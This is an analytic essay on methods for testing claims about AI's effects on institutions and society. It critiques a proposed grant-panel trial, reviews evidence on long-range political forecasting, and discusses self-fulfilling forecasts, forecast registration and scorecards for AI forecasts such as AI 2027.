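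The two safeguards could still help each other for a different reason. An earlier version of the paper suggested that clear records make checking easier and that people document their work better when they expect checks. But that version had a plus sign in the last bracket, so the supposed reinforcement raised R. It also predicted that the two safeguards together would reduce errors by more than the sum of their separate effects. In the first column of the table, R starts at 6.4 and each safeguard alone cuts it by 4.0, so the pair would have to cut it by more than 8.0. Orban now acknowledges that the sum was the wrong comparison. Revising a theory before collecting data is legitimate, but the new sign still lacks a supporting argument.

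### The wrong design for two of the hypotheses

Orban calls the trial a stepped-wedge trial, in which all groups start under the old procedure and switch to the new one at staggered dates in random order (NIH Collaboratory, *PRIM-ER Team Develops Innovative Statistical Techniques for Stepped-Wedge Trials*, 2025). The comparison works like staggered difference-in-differences, except that the switch dates are random. The design is well established, and Taljaard (2025), in *Incomplete Stepped Wedge Cluster Randomized Designs in Practice*, draws on a review of 160 such trials.

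But Orban also writes that ten panels will receive the new procedure and ten will serve as controls. The two descriptions can't both hold for the whole trial, because every panel in a stepped-wedge trial eventually switches. If results vary between panels by 30% of the average, a trial comparing two fixed groups of ten has only about a 56% chance of detecting a 30% reduction. A staggered trial can do better because each panel also serves as its own comparison. But by the last round of planted errors in week 12, few or no panels would still be using the old procedure.

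The sample size has other problems. Orban has replaced the formula for the required number of panels since the earlier version of the paper, but the results are the same, from 12 to 44 depending on how much panels differ. The calculation also assumes 75 applications per panel, but real applications contain no planted errors and so contribute nothing to the main outcome. Orban doesn't say how many errors he would plant. With three per panel, a panel's 95th percentile is just the distance travelled by the error that went furthest.

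The new procedure could also change the measurement, because reviewers who must write down their reasons leave a clear record when they rely on a false claim. In an ordinary panel, the same claim may influence a discussion that nobody records. Its effect would also be very hard to detect in the scores, because reviewers and panel members disagree so much. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026), a study of 2,267 British grant applications, found average correlations of only 0.24 between reviewers and 0.38 between panel members.

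Testing the recovery hypothesis requires withdrawing the treatment, but Orban's plan includes no withdrawal. A stepped-wedge design eventually introduces the treatment at every site, as NIH Collaboratory's *Dissemination and Implementation* notes. The trial's 12 weeks would also be too short. If panels take four weeks to adopt the safeguards, the paper's factor of three means researchers must follow them for more than 12 weeks after the withdrawal alone. "Recovery" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that panels get the safeguards back or that they learn to manage without them. The project page drops the factor of three and predicts only that recovery needs "a larger push" than adoption. A recovery that took twice as long as adoption would contradict the paper's prediction but might be consistent with the project page's.

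Withdrawals do happen outside experiments. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that an academic network had used AI to reject half the proposals in a British cybersecurity funding call before any person read them. Ten days later, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026) reported that the network, CRANE, would reassess all the applications after a backlash. A researcher could study what happens after such reversals, but a scandal also changes how reviewers behave, so the researcher could not attribute the effects to the withdrawal alone.

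The bottleneck hypothesis has a similar gap, because the trial doesn't vary how much panels use AI. Orban proposes to test it by measuring how far errors spread within and between panels, rather than by measuring delay. According to the project page, the hypothesis fails if there is no difference between the two kinds of spread. This is a weak test by Meehl's standard, because some difference is almost certain.

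### From review panels to civilisation

Orban writes that it "remains a hypothesis" that what happens in organisations predicts what happens to a civilisation. A successful trial would show that some safeguards reduce errors in grant panels, but justifying the word "civilizational" in the title would take much more evidence.

Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists 50 activities that used to take enough effort to limit their volume, including patent applications, insurance claims, requests for government records and letters to elected officials. This supports the idea that many institutions face the same pressure, but it doesn't follow that errors spread through all of them according to one formula with the same values.

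Connections between institutions could also reverse the result. Suppose two agencies each have good internal controls, so that an error causes an average of 0.6 new errors in the agency where it occurs. It also causes 0.5 in the other agency, perhaps because each trusts the other's documents. Both numbers are below 1, but their total is 1.1, so errors spread. If a trial measured each agency separately, both would look healthy. Orban's bottleneck hypothesis rests on a similar idea, that institutions can look healthy internally while failing where they meet, so by his own theory we can infer little about a society from a result measured inside panels.

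Societies also differ from panels in ways the formula leaves out. A funder can order every panel to use the same checkpoint, but nobody can do that for courts, newspapers, companies and voters. Some of those groups exist partly to expose each other's mistakes, so they may stop errors that every internal check missed. Others profit from deceiving people and will change their methods once a safeguard works. Orban treats such opponents as fixed, which he lists as a limitation.

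### A repaired design

A better trial would randomly assign 68 panels to four groups of 17, which would get neither safeguard, provenance alone, checking alone, or both. Everything else in Orban's package, such as the scoring guide and blind review, would be the same in all four. Every panel would record its discussions, and coders who don't know which group a panel is in would trace the planted errors as far as the documents allow.

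The coders would estimate R by counting how many new documents or decisions rely on an error for each one that already contains it. To measure b, researchers would also plant harmless true statements. No safeguard should stop these, so they show how far a claim spreads when nobody has a reason to reject it. Researchers could then work out for which groups the formula predicts an R below 1 before they look at the errors.

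The interaction needs its own test:

ratio = (R with both × R with neither) / (R with provenance alone × R with checking alone)

With the safeguards at 0.7 and 0.2, the ratio is 1 if g is 0, about 0.86 if g is 0.5, and about 0.66 if g is 1. If the same errors tend to defeat both safeguards, the ratio will be above 1. Orban's formula and the objection to its sign therefore predict opposite results.

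If R varies by about 30% between panels in the same group, 68 panels are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a full interaction. Detecting one of half that strength would take about 464 panels, which would probably require several funders to work together. Each safeguard's separate effect is much easier to detect, because half the panels have the safeguard and half don't. With 68 panels, the trial could detect a reduction of about 18%.

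The trial would run for at least six months, with three fabricated applications per panel each month. Six months would give 306 planted errors in the group with both safeguards, enough to test Orban's strong claim that an outdated authorisation can't get past even one checkpoint with context binding. The checking would have to include context binding for this test.

| Hypothesis | Test | Result that counts against it |
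|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | Plant one outdated but validly signed document in each fabricated application | Two or more of the 306 get past the first checkpoint in panels with both safeguards |
| Bottleneck | In a separate trial, give AI drafting tools to a random half of panels and leave the handover to the funder's finance office unchanged | The finance office's median delay is less than 20% longer for panels with the tools |
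| Two safeguards | Compare the four groups | R is below 1 with one safeguard, or is not below 1 with both, where the measured b implies otherwise |
| Interaction | Calculate the ratio above | The ratio is 1 or more, with an uncertainty range that excludes 0.86 |
| Recovery | Withdraw both safeguards for three months from a random half of the panels that had them, then restore them | Panels take no more than three times as long to regain their earlier error rate as they first took to reach it |

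The thresholds of two errors and 20% are judgements. Orban might prefer others, but he would have to choose them before the trial. He should also publish a probability for each result and register the plan with one main outcome, preferably the reduction in R with both safeguards.

The formula should be tested on a second kind of institution before anyone draws conclusions about society. Researchers could measure b, p and t at several permit agencies, calculate R for each using the g estimated from the grant panels, and publish the results before planting any errors there. If these predictions are no closer to the R values then measured than the grant panels' average R is, the formula doesn't carry over even to another kind of office.

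## Testing claims about decades and the structure of societies

A trial in grant panels takes months and can include dozens of panels. A claim about what AI will have done to society by 2050 is harder to test because there is only one world to observe, and the person who made the claim may have retired before anyone can check it.

### Why long-range claims are hard to test

Nobody can compare a 2050 with AI to a 2050 without it. This is a severe problem for claims about the whole world, such as that AI will end independent states. The problem is milder for claims about countries in general, since there are nearly 200 of them, although they influence each other so much that they amount to far fewer separate cases.

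Feedback is also slow. Someone who makes a 25-year forecast at 40 learns the result at 65, too late to get better with practice. But most forecasts for 2050 imply something about 2030 as well, so a forecaster rarely has to wait the full period for the first evidence.

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes Luke Muehlhauser's search for old forecasts to grade. He wanted to know how much the charitable funder should rely on forecasts made ten or more years ahead, but he could learn little from past ones. Some were clear enough to check, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 (it reached about 370). Others were ambiguous. In 1964, forecasters expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. That sounds like the internet, but whether the forecast was right depends on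 whether "wide access" means thousands of users or billions.

Even precise forecasts can be hard to test when good data are lacking. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. A study that Open Philanthropy commissioned found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Muehlhauser also found that forecasters rarely gave probabilities and that he usually had no simple baseline to compare their forecasts with. Most had no plan to check their results, which left them little reason to try hard. Even when one method did better than another, the studies seldom showed why. He was unsure how much these exercises could reveal about the funder's own forecasts, which were quite different.

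Most of these are faults in how people wrote their forecasts, and later forecasters can avoid them. A concept whose meaning changes is harder to deal with. Three American states now define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By 2040 that may be an ordinary amount of computing, and a forecast about "frontier models" would cover thousands of unremarkable products. Defining them as the ten models trained with the most computing power that year would keep the forecast closer to its purpose.

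Popper raised a deeper objection in *The Poverty of Historicism*. He argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, and anyone who could predict what people will discover would already know it. The argument seems especially relevant to AI, which is a product of new knowledge and now produces more of it.

Popper's argument is convincing about the content of discoveries, but a forecaster can predict that a discovery will happen without knowing what it will be. In 2025, without needing to know the proof, LEAP's median expert gave AI a 60% chance of substantially helping to solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics by 2040. AI did so in 2026, presumably much sooner than most of the experts expected, so Popper was right that such forecasts are unreliable.

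Popper also applied his conclusion only to developments that new knowledge can affect, and he accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. Some features of society depend little on discoveries. For example, the United States will very probably still have two senators per state in 2050, whatever AI can do by then. Forecasters can account for Popper's argument by giving wide ranges when the outcome depends on AI's abilities.

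### Forecasts scored after 25 years

The best evidence on long-range political forecasting comes from predictions that Tetlock and colleagues collected in 1988 and 1997. They deliberately asked about things that change slowly. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a similar list and also judged 40 possible changes to borders by secession, force or negotiation.

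Four of the 13 specialized in nuclear weapons. Of the 34, 11 specialized in nuclear weapons and nine in secession and border disputes. They all spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. They had to round anything below 5% down to zero, and 65% of all their answers were zero.

The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. One baseline predicts no change. The other uses the observed frequency of change as the forecast probability for every case, though nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

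| Forecast | Experts | Non-experts | True base rate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

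Over all three periods, the experts averaged 0.034 on nuclear weapons and the non-experts 0.057. On borders the experts did slightly worse, at 0.097 against 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain. The experts on nuclear weapons gave higher probabilities than non-experts to the countries that did go nuclear within 25 years (an average of 72% against 52%) and lower probabilities to those that didn't (9% against 13%), so they were not simply alarmists.

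Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear proliferation is better understood than changes to borders. A few questions may be enough to reproduce the experts' nuclear forecasts: whether a country has a weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is at stake, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions stop it. There seem to be fewer reliable principles for predicting when borders will move.

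The paper acknowledges several weaknesses, including small samples, a crude measure of expertise, the coarse probability scale and the rush. It also acknowledges that its questions were fairly easy and covered a calm period of history. Borders changed within 25 years in nine of the 40 cases (23%), and candidates became declared nuclear powers in five of 42 cases (12%).

Those five cases come from only three countries, because forecasters judged Pakistan and North Korea in both years and India only in 1988. Pakistan's tests in 1998 followed India's within weeks, so the successes depend on perhaps two separate developments. But the significance test treated 126 combinations of country and period as separate observations. The experts' advantage is probably real, since they also raised fewer false alarms, but it is less certain than the test suggests.

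The study shows that some 25-year forecasts can beat a base rate, even one calculated with hindsight. The question of whether a country will train its own leading AI model by 2050 may be like the nuclear questions, because the country will need chips, electricity and engineers that outsiders can count years earlier. The question of whether a federation will break up over AI policy is more like the questions about borders.

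### How a small yearly risk adds up

If an event has the same chance f every year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

In Tetlock and colleagues' example, a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war compounds to a 63.4% chance over a century. Adding the yearly risks would wrongly give 100%, and averaging them would wrongly give 1%.

We can use the formula to find inconsistent forecasts long before the outcomes are known. Suppose someone gives a binding global treaty on AI a 50% chance by the end of 2050. If the yearly chance is constant from the end of 2026, it is about 2.8%, which gives about 11% by the end of 2030. If the same person gives only 1% by the end of 2030, they must expect the yearly chance to rise sharply later, and we can ask them why.

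In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues also asked about the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat. The table compares the average answers with the chances that the ten-year answers would imply if the risk stayed constant over time.

| Period | Experts | Implied | Non-experts | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | | 13% | |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
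| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts' averages are close to the formula's values, but the non-experts' averages rise far too slowly. In the forecasts about nuclear weapons programmes and borders, most people who started at 10% or more also raised their figures too little for longer periods.

The formula assumes a constant risk, but uncertainty about the risk changes the answer. Suppose the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0% or 2%. The chance in the first year is still 1% on average, but the chance over a century is only 43%, because there is a 50% chance that there is no risk at all. For the same reason, the average answer of a group that disagrees should rise more slowly than the formula implies, which accounts for some of the non-experts' shortfall. After 25 years without the event, the forecaster should also lower the yearly chance from 1% to about 0.75%, because those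 years are evidence that the risk is 0%.

### A forecast of unrest around 2020

Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, made one of the best-known structural forecasts in a one-page letter to *Nature* in February 2010. According to *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020), he wrote that the United States and western Europe were likely to see "growing instability" over the following ten years. The forecast specifies places, a period and a direction, but no measure of instability, no threshold and no probability beyond "likely". Turchin later explained that the letter had to be very short and that he published the model and data afterwards in a longer article.

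The model combines three pressures into a Political Stress Indicator:

stress = popular discontent × competition among elites × weakness of the state

Discontent rises when wages fall behind GDP per head, and when more people live in cities or are in their twenties. Competition rises when there are more rich, educated or ambitious people than the economy and the government can provide with incomes and posts. Turchin calls this elite overproduction. The model measures the weakness of the state by multiplying its debt as a share of GDP by the share of people who distrust the government. A country with debts equal to its GDP and 80% distrust would score 0.8 on this part. Because the model multiplies the three pressures together, a 30% rise in each more than doubles the total.

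Ten years later, Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against a database of demonstrations and riots that ran to 2018. Both had increased about tenfold in the United States after 2010, and Britain followed the same pattern. They also rose in France, Italy and Spain. Unrest had been declining in these countries for decades before 2010, so Turchin deserves credit for predicting a rise when extending the trend would have predicted a further decline.

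The evidence for his theory is weaker than the evidence for his forecast. He and Korotayev chose their measure of instability after the decade had largely passed. They chose it because revolutions and purges are too rare in rich democracies to be useful measures. But most of the American increase was peaceful. Demonstrations outnumbered riots by five to one after 2010, so someone who considers demonstrations a normal part of democracy could deny that the country had become less stable.

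A much simpler rule would also have predicted trouble around 2020. American political violence peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and adding another 50 years gives 2020. Turchin discovered this pattern himself but left it out of the model behind the forecast. *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010* (Turchin, 2012) has a database of 1,590 violent events, but the pattern is not strong, because 230 years have room for only four or five 50-year cycles and the peak due around 1820 is missing.

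The similar rise in all five countries may add little to the case, because something they shared, such as the financial crisis of 2008 or the spread of social media, could have pushed them all the same way. If more and less turbulence were equally likely, the chance of all five becoming more turbulent would be about 3% if the countries moved independently, but 50% if they moved together. Turchin and Korotayev had full models for only two of the five, so they can't show that the pressures in their theory rose in the other three.

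Other critics question the theory itself. Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* disputes that the country has too many elites. The historian Bret Devereaux objected in *Fireside Friday* (2021) that cliodynamics, the field Turchin founded to study history with mathematical models, takes historical data out of context. Turchin replied in *on testing theories in history* that the idea of elite overproduction had done quite well in empirical tests.

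Few of the studies were designed as tests, however. In their review, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) counted 35 works mainly about the theory. Sixteen of these applied it to a case, and only two set out to test it. One of those two was the check on the 2010 forecast, which the model's own authors carried out.

If growing unrest had an 80% chance under the theory and a 50% chance under its rivals taken together, the outcome favours the theory by 1.6 to 1. The prediction would have been a far better test if it had specified the database, the expected increase and the countries where pressure was low enough that unrest should not grow.

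### Testing a theory on the past

Turchin and Korotayev accept that forecasts can't be the main test of such theories, because each one takes at least ten years. They rely mostly on retrodiction, which means predicting facts about the past that weren't known to the people who developed the theory. This can be a fair test, as long as those people really didn't know the facts. For example, the sociologist Jack Goldstone developed the original theory from the English Civil War, so that war can't also confirm it.

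Turchin and Korotayev list about 20 studies, on cases from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt. Nearly all of them are about crises, but a test on the past also needs periods without one. If, for example, pressure had been high before 18 of 20 crises but also in 90% of the quiet periods, it wouldn't help to predict a crisis.

Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos found that most applications of the theory report a good fit without stating what a bad fit would have looked like. One exception they identify is a study by Kondor and Turchin, which tested whether exhausted soil could explain why early farming populations boomed and collapsed, and concluded that it could not.

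Gaps in the historical record can also produce a false result. In 2019, *Nature* published a study of when people began to believe in moralising gods, who punish human wrongdoing. It used Seshat, a large database of past societies, and reported that these beliefs appeared after societies had become large and complex. Beheim and colleagues then showed that most of the relevant data points were missing and that the study had treated them as evidence that such gods were absent. When they used only the observed data, or filled the gaps with a standard statistical method, the order reversed. The study was retracted in 2021.

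This error could have produced the original finding, because small early societies rarely left written accounts of their beliefs. If a researcher enters "no moralising god" for every century without records, the gods will seem to appear when writing does, and writing tends to come with large, complex societies.

Researchers who study AI governance could easily make the same mistake. Suppose countries begin to publish reports of AI accidents only after they set up a regulator. If a database records zero accidents for the earlier years, regulators will seem to cause accidents. Researchers should instead mark those years as unknown and check whether their conclusion holds with both a low and a high guess for the number of accidents.

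Anyone testing a theory on the past should write down the prediction before collecting the data, and have people who don't know the prediction code the data. It also helps to set aside data from some regions until the theory is final.

### Why neighbouring societies are not separate cases

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies, and the statistician Francis Galton asked how many of those societies had copied a custom from one another or inherited it from common ancestors. If ten neighbouring peoples share a religion and a form of government because one empire imposed both, they provide one example of the two going together, and counting them as ten greatly exaggerates the evidence.

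Correlation between societies in the same region can greatly reduce the information in a sample. Suppose a researcher studies 30 societies, five in each of six regions, and outcomes within a region have a correlation of 0.6. Each region then provides about as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or roughly 1.5, independent societies, so the whole sample is equivalent to about nine.

Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that their cases are not truly independent, and modern countries are even more closely connected. The 27 members of the European Union adopted the AI Act in one shared decision. If trust in government then rises in all of them, the result is much closer to one success than to 27. Governments that buy AI systems from the same few companies will also tend to have the same failures at the same time.

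Sampling societies that are far apart helps. Seshat started with 30 areas spread over ten world regions for this reason, though its coverage is uneven. Researchers can also count regions instead of countries, or estimate how much each country's choice depended on its neighbours' choices. None of these methods works for a claim about the world as a whole, because there is only one case.

### Early indicators

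If a structural claim describes a chain of causes, the first links should appear long before the last. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to find early warnings of large changes caused by AI. Experts list milestones on the way to an event, then draw arrows from each milestone to those it makes possible. They then pick out the milestones that lead to many others or that all later ones depend on.

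One of their examples is voter manipulation. They suggest interviewing people who run online political campaigns about what holds them back. If the answer is that voters stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot, language experts would then map the abilities a more convincing bot needs. One of those abilities, such as recognising the emotion in a message, might serve as the warning.

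AI systems have passed that milestone since 2021, so the chain can now be tested. If fluent bots have not made manipulation cheaper or more effective, language was not the real obstacle. Cremer and Whittlestone offered the example only as an illustration. Their one detailed map shows the route to human-level AI, and they drew it themselves after interviews with 25 experts. They acknowledge that such maps will be very uncertain and that only trials can show how accurate the method is.

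An early indicator is most useful when the forecaster attaches a date to each link. Take the claim that by 2050 most governments will depend on a few AI companies that they can't afford to defy. Its supporters could commit to three steps, using a fixed list of 30 governments:

| By the end of | Prediction |
|---|---|
| 2030 | At least 20 of the governments use an outside company's AI model to decide or draft decisions on taxes or benefits |
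| 2035 | In unannounced trials, at least half of the offices that use such a model complete less than half their normal work in a week without it |
| 2042 | At least five of the governments have weakened a rule after a supplier publicly threatened to withdraw its service |

The first step happening would be weak evidence for the claim, because people who reject the claim also expect governments to adopt AI. If supporters give the step a 95% chance and opponents 80%, the evidence favours the supporters by only 1.2 to 1 if it happens, but favours the opponents by 4 to 1 if it doesn't. Early steps often work this way, because a theory that requires a step is hard to defend without it. The second step separates the two sides better. If supporters give it an 80% chance once the first has happened, and opponents 40%, the evidence favours the supporters by 2 to 1 if it happens and the opponents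 by 3 to 1 if it doesn't.

A reader who started at 50% would be at about 70% in 2035 if both steps had happened, and at about 28% if only the first had. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that governments might depend heavily on a supplier and still regulate it.

### Trusting people with a good short-term record

Researchers can also score forecasters on short-term questions and give more weight to the long-term forecasts of those who do well. Results from Tetlock and colleagues offer some support for this. The nuclear experts were ahead after five years and still ahead after 25. Error also grew about two and a half times as fast on questions about borders, where expertise gave no early advantage.

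Tetlock and colleagues extended these trends with curves. After slightly more than 50 years, forecasts about borders would be no better than answering 50% to every question, while the nuclear experts would still do better than that after a century. But each curve rests on results at only three points in time, all within 25 years, so the projection to a century is little more than a guess.

A good track record helps us judge long-range forecasts only if the most accurate forecasters disagree with the rest. On nuclear war, the experts had better scores after 10 and 25 years, but their forecasts for 100 years were almost the same as everyone else's (40% and 42%), so knowing who was more accurate does little to help us estimate the risk up to 2097.

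A forecaster's record can also depend on a single event not happening. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts' average score on that subject would have been 0.85 and the non-experts' 0.73 (lower is better), because the experts had given war a lower chance. Good forecasters tend to assume that risks will continue at a steady rate, so they can do badly when the rate jumps. If AI transforms government, forecasters who earned their records in calmer years may be slow to notice.

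A tournament on AI and institutions could collect forecasts for 2028, 2032 and 2050 from the same people now. In 2032, the organisers could check whether the people who did best on the 2028 questions also did best on the 2032 questions. If they didn't, the organisers would have little reason to give their 2050 forecasts extra weight.

### Letting a later panel decide

Some questions may never have an agreed answer. In 2030, people will probably still argue about whether AI progress has been slow or rapid. A question writer can get around this by asking what a later panel will say, so that anyone can score the forecasts.

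In its first wave in 2025, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked its panellists to forecast what percentage of them would choose each one as the best match for actual progress at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance that progress would be rapid.

A share of votes and a probability are different things, as an election forecast shows. A candidate whom forecasters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. Here is how two LEAP experts with very different beliefs could have given the same answer:

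- Anna thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and otherwise 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her average is (0.2 × 90%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 26%.
- Ben is certain that progress won't be rapid, but thinks that 26% of the panel will say it was.

Even Anna's answer depends on the scoring. LEAP used squared error, so her best answer was her average, 26%. With absolute error, it would have been 10%, because she thinks that is by far the most likely share.

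Critics noticed the mistake within weeks of the report's publication in November 2025. The institute first agreed to clarify that the scenarios were only the best matches among three, since the real world might fit none of them well. By early December it had also restated the results as predicted shares of the panel. The new wording is accurate, but it can't correct the answers already given. At least one participant said they had answered as if the question asked for a probability, and nobody knows how many others did the same.

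The institute had good reasons for asking about the panel. It wanted a question it could score, and it trusted the panel's collective judgement more than any one expert's. Its researchers also pointed out that other evidence supported the report's main findings. The problem mostly affected this question, although it was one of those outsiders were most likely to quote.

A better survey would first ask each expert for a probability for each scenario, which might never be scored. It would then ask how they expect the panel to vote if progress turns out, in their own view, to be slow, moderate or rapid. Anna and Ben would then give completely different answers. Before anyone forecasts the panel's later votes, the panel should also vote on a few concrete descriptions of the past, such as AI progress from 2020 to 2025. Its verdict in 2030 won't be worth predicting if its members can't agree on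 what has already happened.

Panels are least reliable for questions about the distant future. An organiser could ask forecasters today to predict what probability a panel in 2035 will give to most countries being democracies in 2100. Forecasters would get their scores in nine years instead of 74, and the later panel would have more information than anyone has now, but it still wouldn't know the answer. If pessimism became fashionable among the panel's members in 2034, the forecasters who had predicted that fashion would score best.

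## Publishing, grading and learning from forecasts

People who read forecasts about AI may act on them and change the outcome. A forecaster therefore has to consider the effects of publishing a number before choosing it.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to make it true. His main example was a sound bank that collapses because customers hear a rumour that it is about to fail and all withdraw their money at once. He had described the opposite case in 1936. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer as wealth became more concentrated, and socialists who spread this idea encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the process.

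Suppose a security institute is studying the risk that hackers using AI will shut down a regional power grid within two years. It puts the chance at 80% if nobody is warned. The higher the probability p that it publishes, the more electricity companies spend on defence, so that

true chance = 0.8 − 0.6p

If the institute publishes 80%, the chance falls to 32%. If it publishes 32%, companies relax and the chance is about 61%. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is 50%, which is the solution to p = 0.8 − 0.6p.

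But publishing 80% does more good than publishing 50%, because it makes a blackout less likely. It also worsens the institute's expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.45, so an institute that cares about its record has a reason to play down its warnings.

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that a self-consistent forecast exists if people's reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome. On a graph with the published probability along the bottom and the resulting chance up the side, a continuous reaction is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal where the two are equal.

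The result has several limits. Sometimes no published number is correct. Suppose companies ignore any figure below 50% but all upgrade their defences at 50% or more, which cuts the chance from 80% to 20%. Publishing a figure below 50% then leaves the chance at 80%, and publishing any other figure lowers it to 20%, so the forecast is always wrong. There can also be more than one correct number. If countries join an AI testing network only when they expect others to join, either a 10% or a 90% forecast might prove correct, and the forecaster would in effect be choosing between them. Even when there is a single correct number, the institute needs to know how strongly companies react to warnings to find it, and that may be harder to estimate than the risk itself.

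Scoring can make a self-fulfilling forecast worse. If publishing a forecast of p makes the true chance 0.1 + 0.8p, only a forecast of 50% matches the chance it produces, but the forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by publishing 0% or 100%. The Brier score is guaranteed to reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

### Sealed, explained and conditional forecasts

Someone who only wants to test a theory can seal the forecast by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the forecast file, and releasing the file after the deadline. Anyone can then recalculate the code, which would be different if even one comma had changed. However, a dishonest forecaster could seal ten contradictory forecasts and open only the successful one. A third party should keep a list of all the sealed files and open them all on the same day.

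People have to read a warning for it to do any good, so sealing it is no use. The institute could instead include the reaction it expects in the forecast: "80% if electricity companies keep to their current plans, but 50% overall, because we expect this warning to double their spending on defence." The claim about spending is also a forecast that anyone can check.

The institute could also publish only the first figure, which assumes that nobody takes new action. AI Futures Project adopted a similar assumption in August 2026, when it announced that its forecasts assume AI development will go as fast as is technically feasible. Its supplementary materials had previously implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although some of its forecasters were assuming there would be none.

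The condition makes sense for people who hope to prevent what they predict. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and called on developers to pause or slow down. If developers do pause, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. But the condition needs its own resolution rule, or a forecaster could blame a missed date on any law that delayed a single data centre.

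### Was the warning wrong, or did it work?

If people act on a warning and nothing bad happens, the forecaster can say that the warning worked, and critics can say that there was never any danger. People still argue this way about the year 2000 computer problem. Programmers spent years repairing computers that stored the year as two digits, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Countries that prepared much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the work was unnecessary, but those countries relied less on computers and benefited from repairs made by foreign suppliers.

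When a predicted harm doesn't happen, how strongly that counts against the warning depends on whether anybody acted on it. Suppose the chance of a successful attack on the power grid within two years is 80% without new defences and 20% with them if the warning is sound, and 5% either way if it is mistaken. Two years without a successful attack would then favour "mistaken" by 4.75 to 1 if companies did nothing, but by only about 1.2 to 1 if they built defences.

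Once people have acted on a warning, the outcome alone is weak evidence of whether the warning was right. Stronger evidence would be that the new defences stopped real attacks, or that companies that ignored the warning suffered more than those that heeded it. The institute could predict beforehand, for example, that the new defences will block at least three serious attempts by the end of 2028. If nobody tries to attack, the warning was probably exaggerated.

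### What to register

To register a forecast is to fix it before anyone knows the outcome, in a place where the forecaster can't alter it. The entry should contain the date, the exact wording, the probability and the result that would change the forecaster's mind. Suppose someone believes that Congress will restrict advanced AI only after a serious accident. They could use the earlier question about a law that lets the government keep unsafe models off the market:

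| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 7 December 2026 |
| Wording | By 31 January 2029 the United States will enact such a law, without an AI accident having first killed ten people or caused $1 billion of damage |
| Probability | 7% |
| Present confidence in the theory | 70% |
| Confidence if the event happens | 40% |
| Confidence if it doesn't | 72% |

The last two figures follow from Bayes' rule if the theory gives the event a 4% probability and its rivals give it 14%. Writing them down stops the forecaster from abandoning the theory after one surprise or treating two years without a law as strong evidence for it.

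*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the forecasts in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict, so readers can check the grader's judgments as well as Aschenbrenner's forecasts.

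Forecasters who intend to keep their wording fixed can still change it. The State of AI Report is an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. State of AI Report (2026), which explains the review's methods, states that the wording never changes after publication. But the public scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), notes that the 2024 edition broadened one of the 2023 predictions. The broader version, that a large AI company "acquires or builds" a company making chips for running AI models, counts as correct. The evidence given includes no acquisition, only that OpenAI's Sam Altman was reportedly raising huge sums and that large cloud companies were designing their own chips.

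### Grading the claims about government in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of how AI might develop, with two endings. They wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy, and they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

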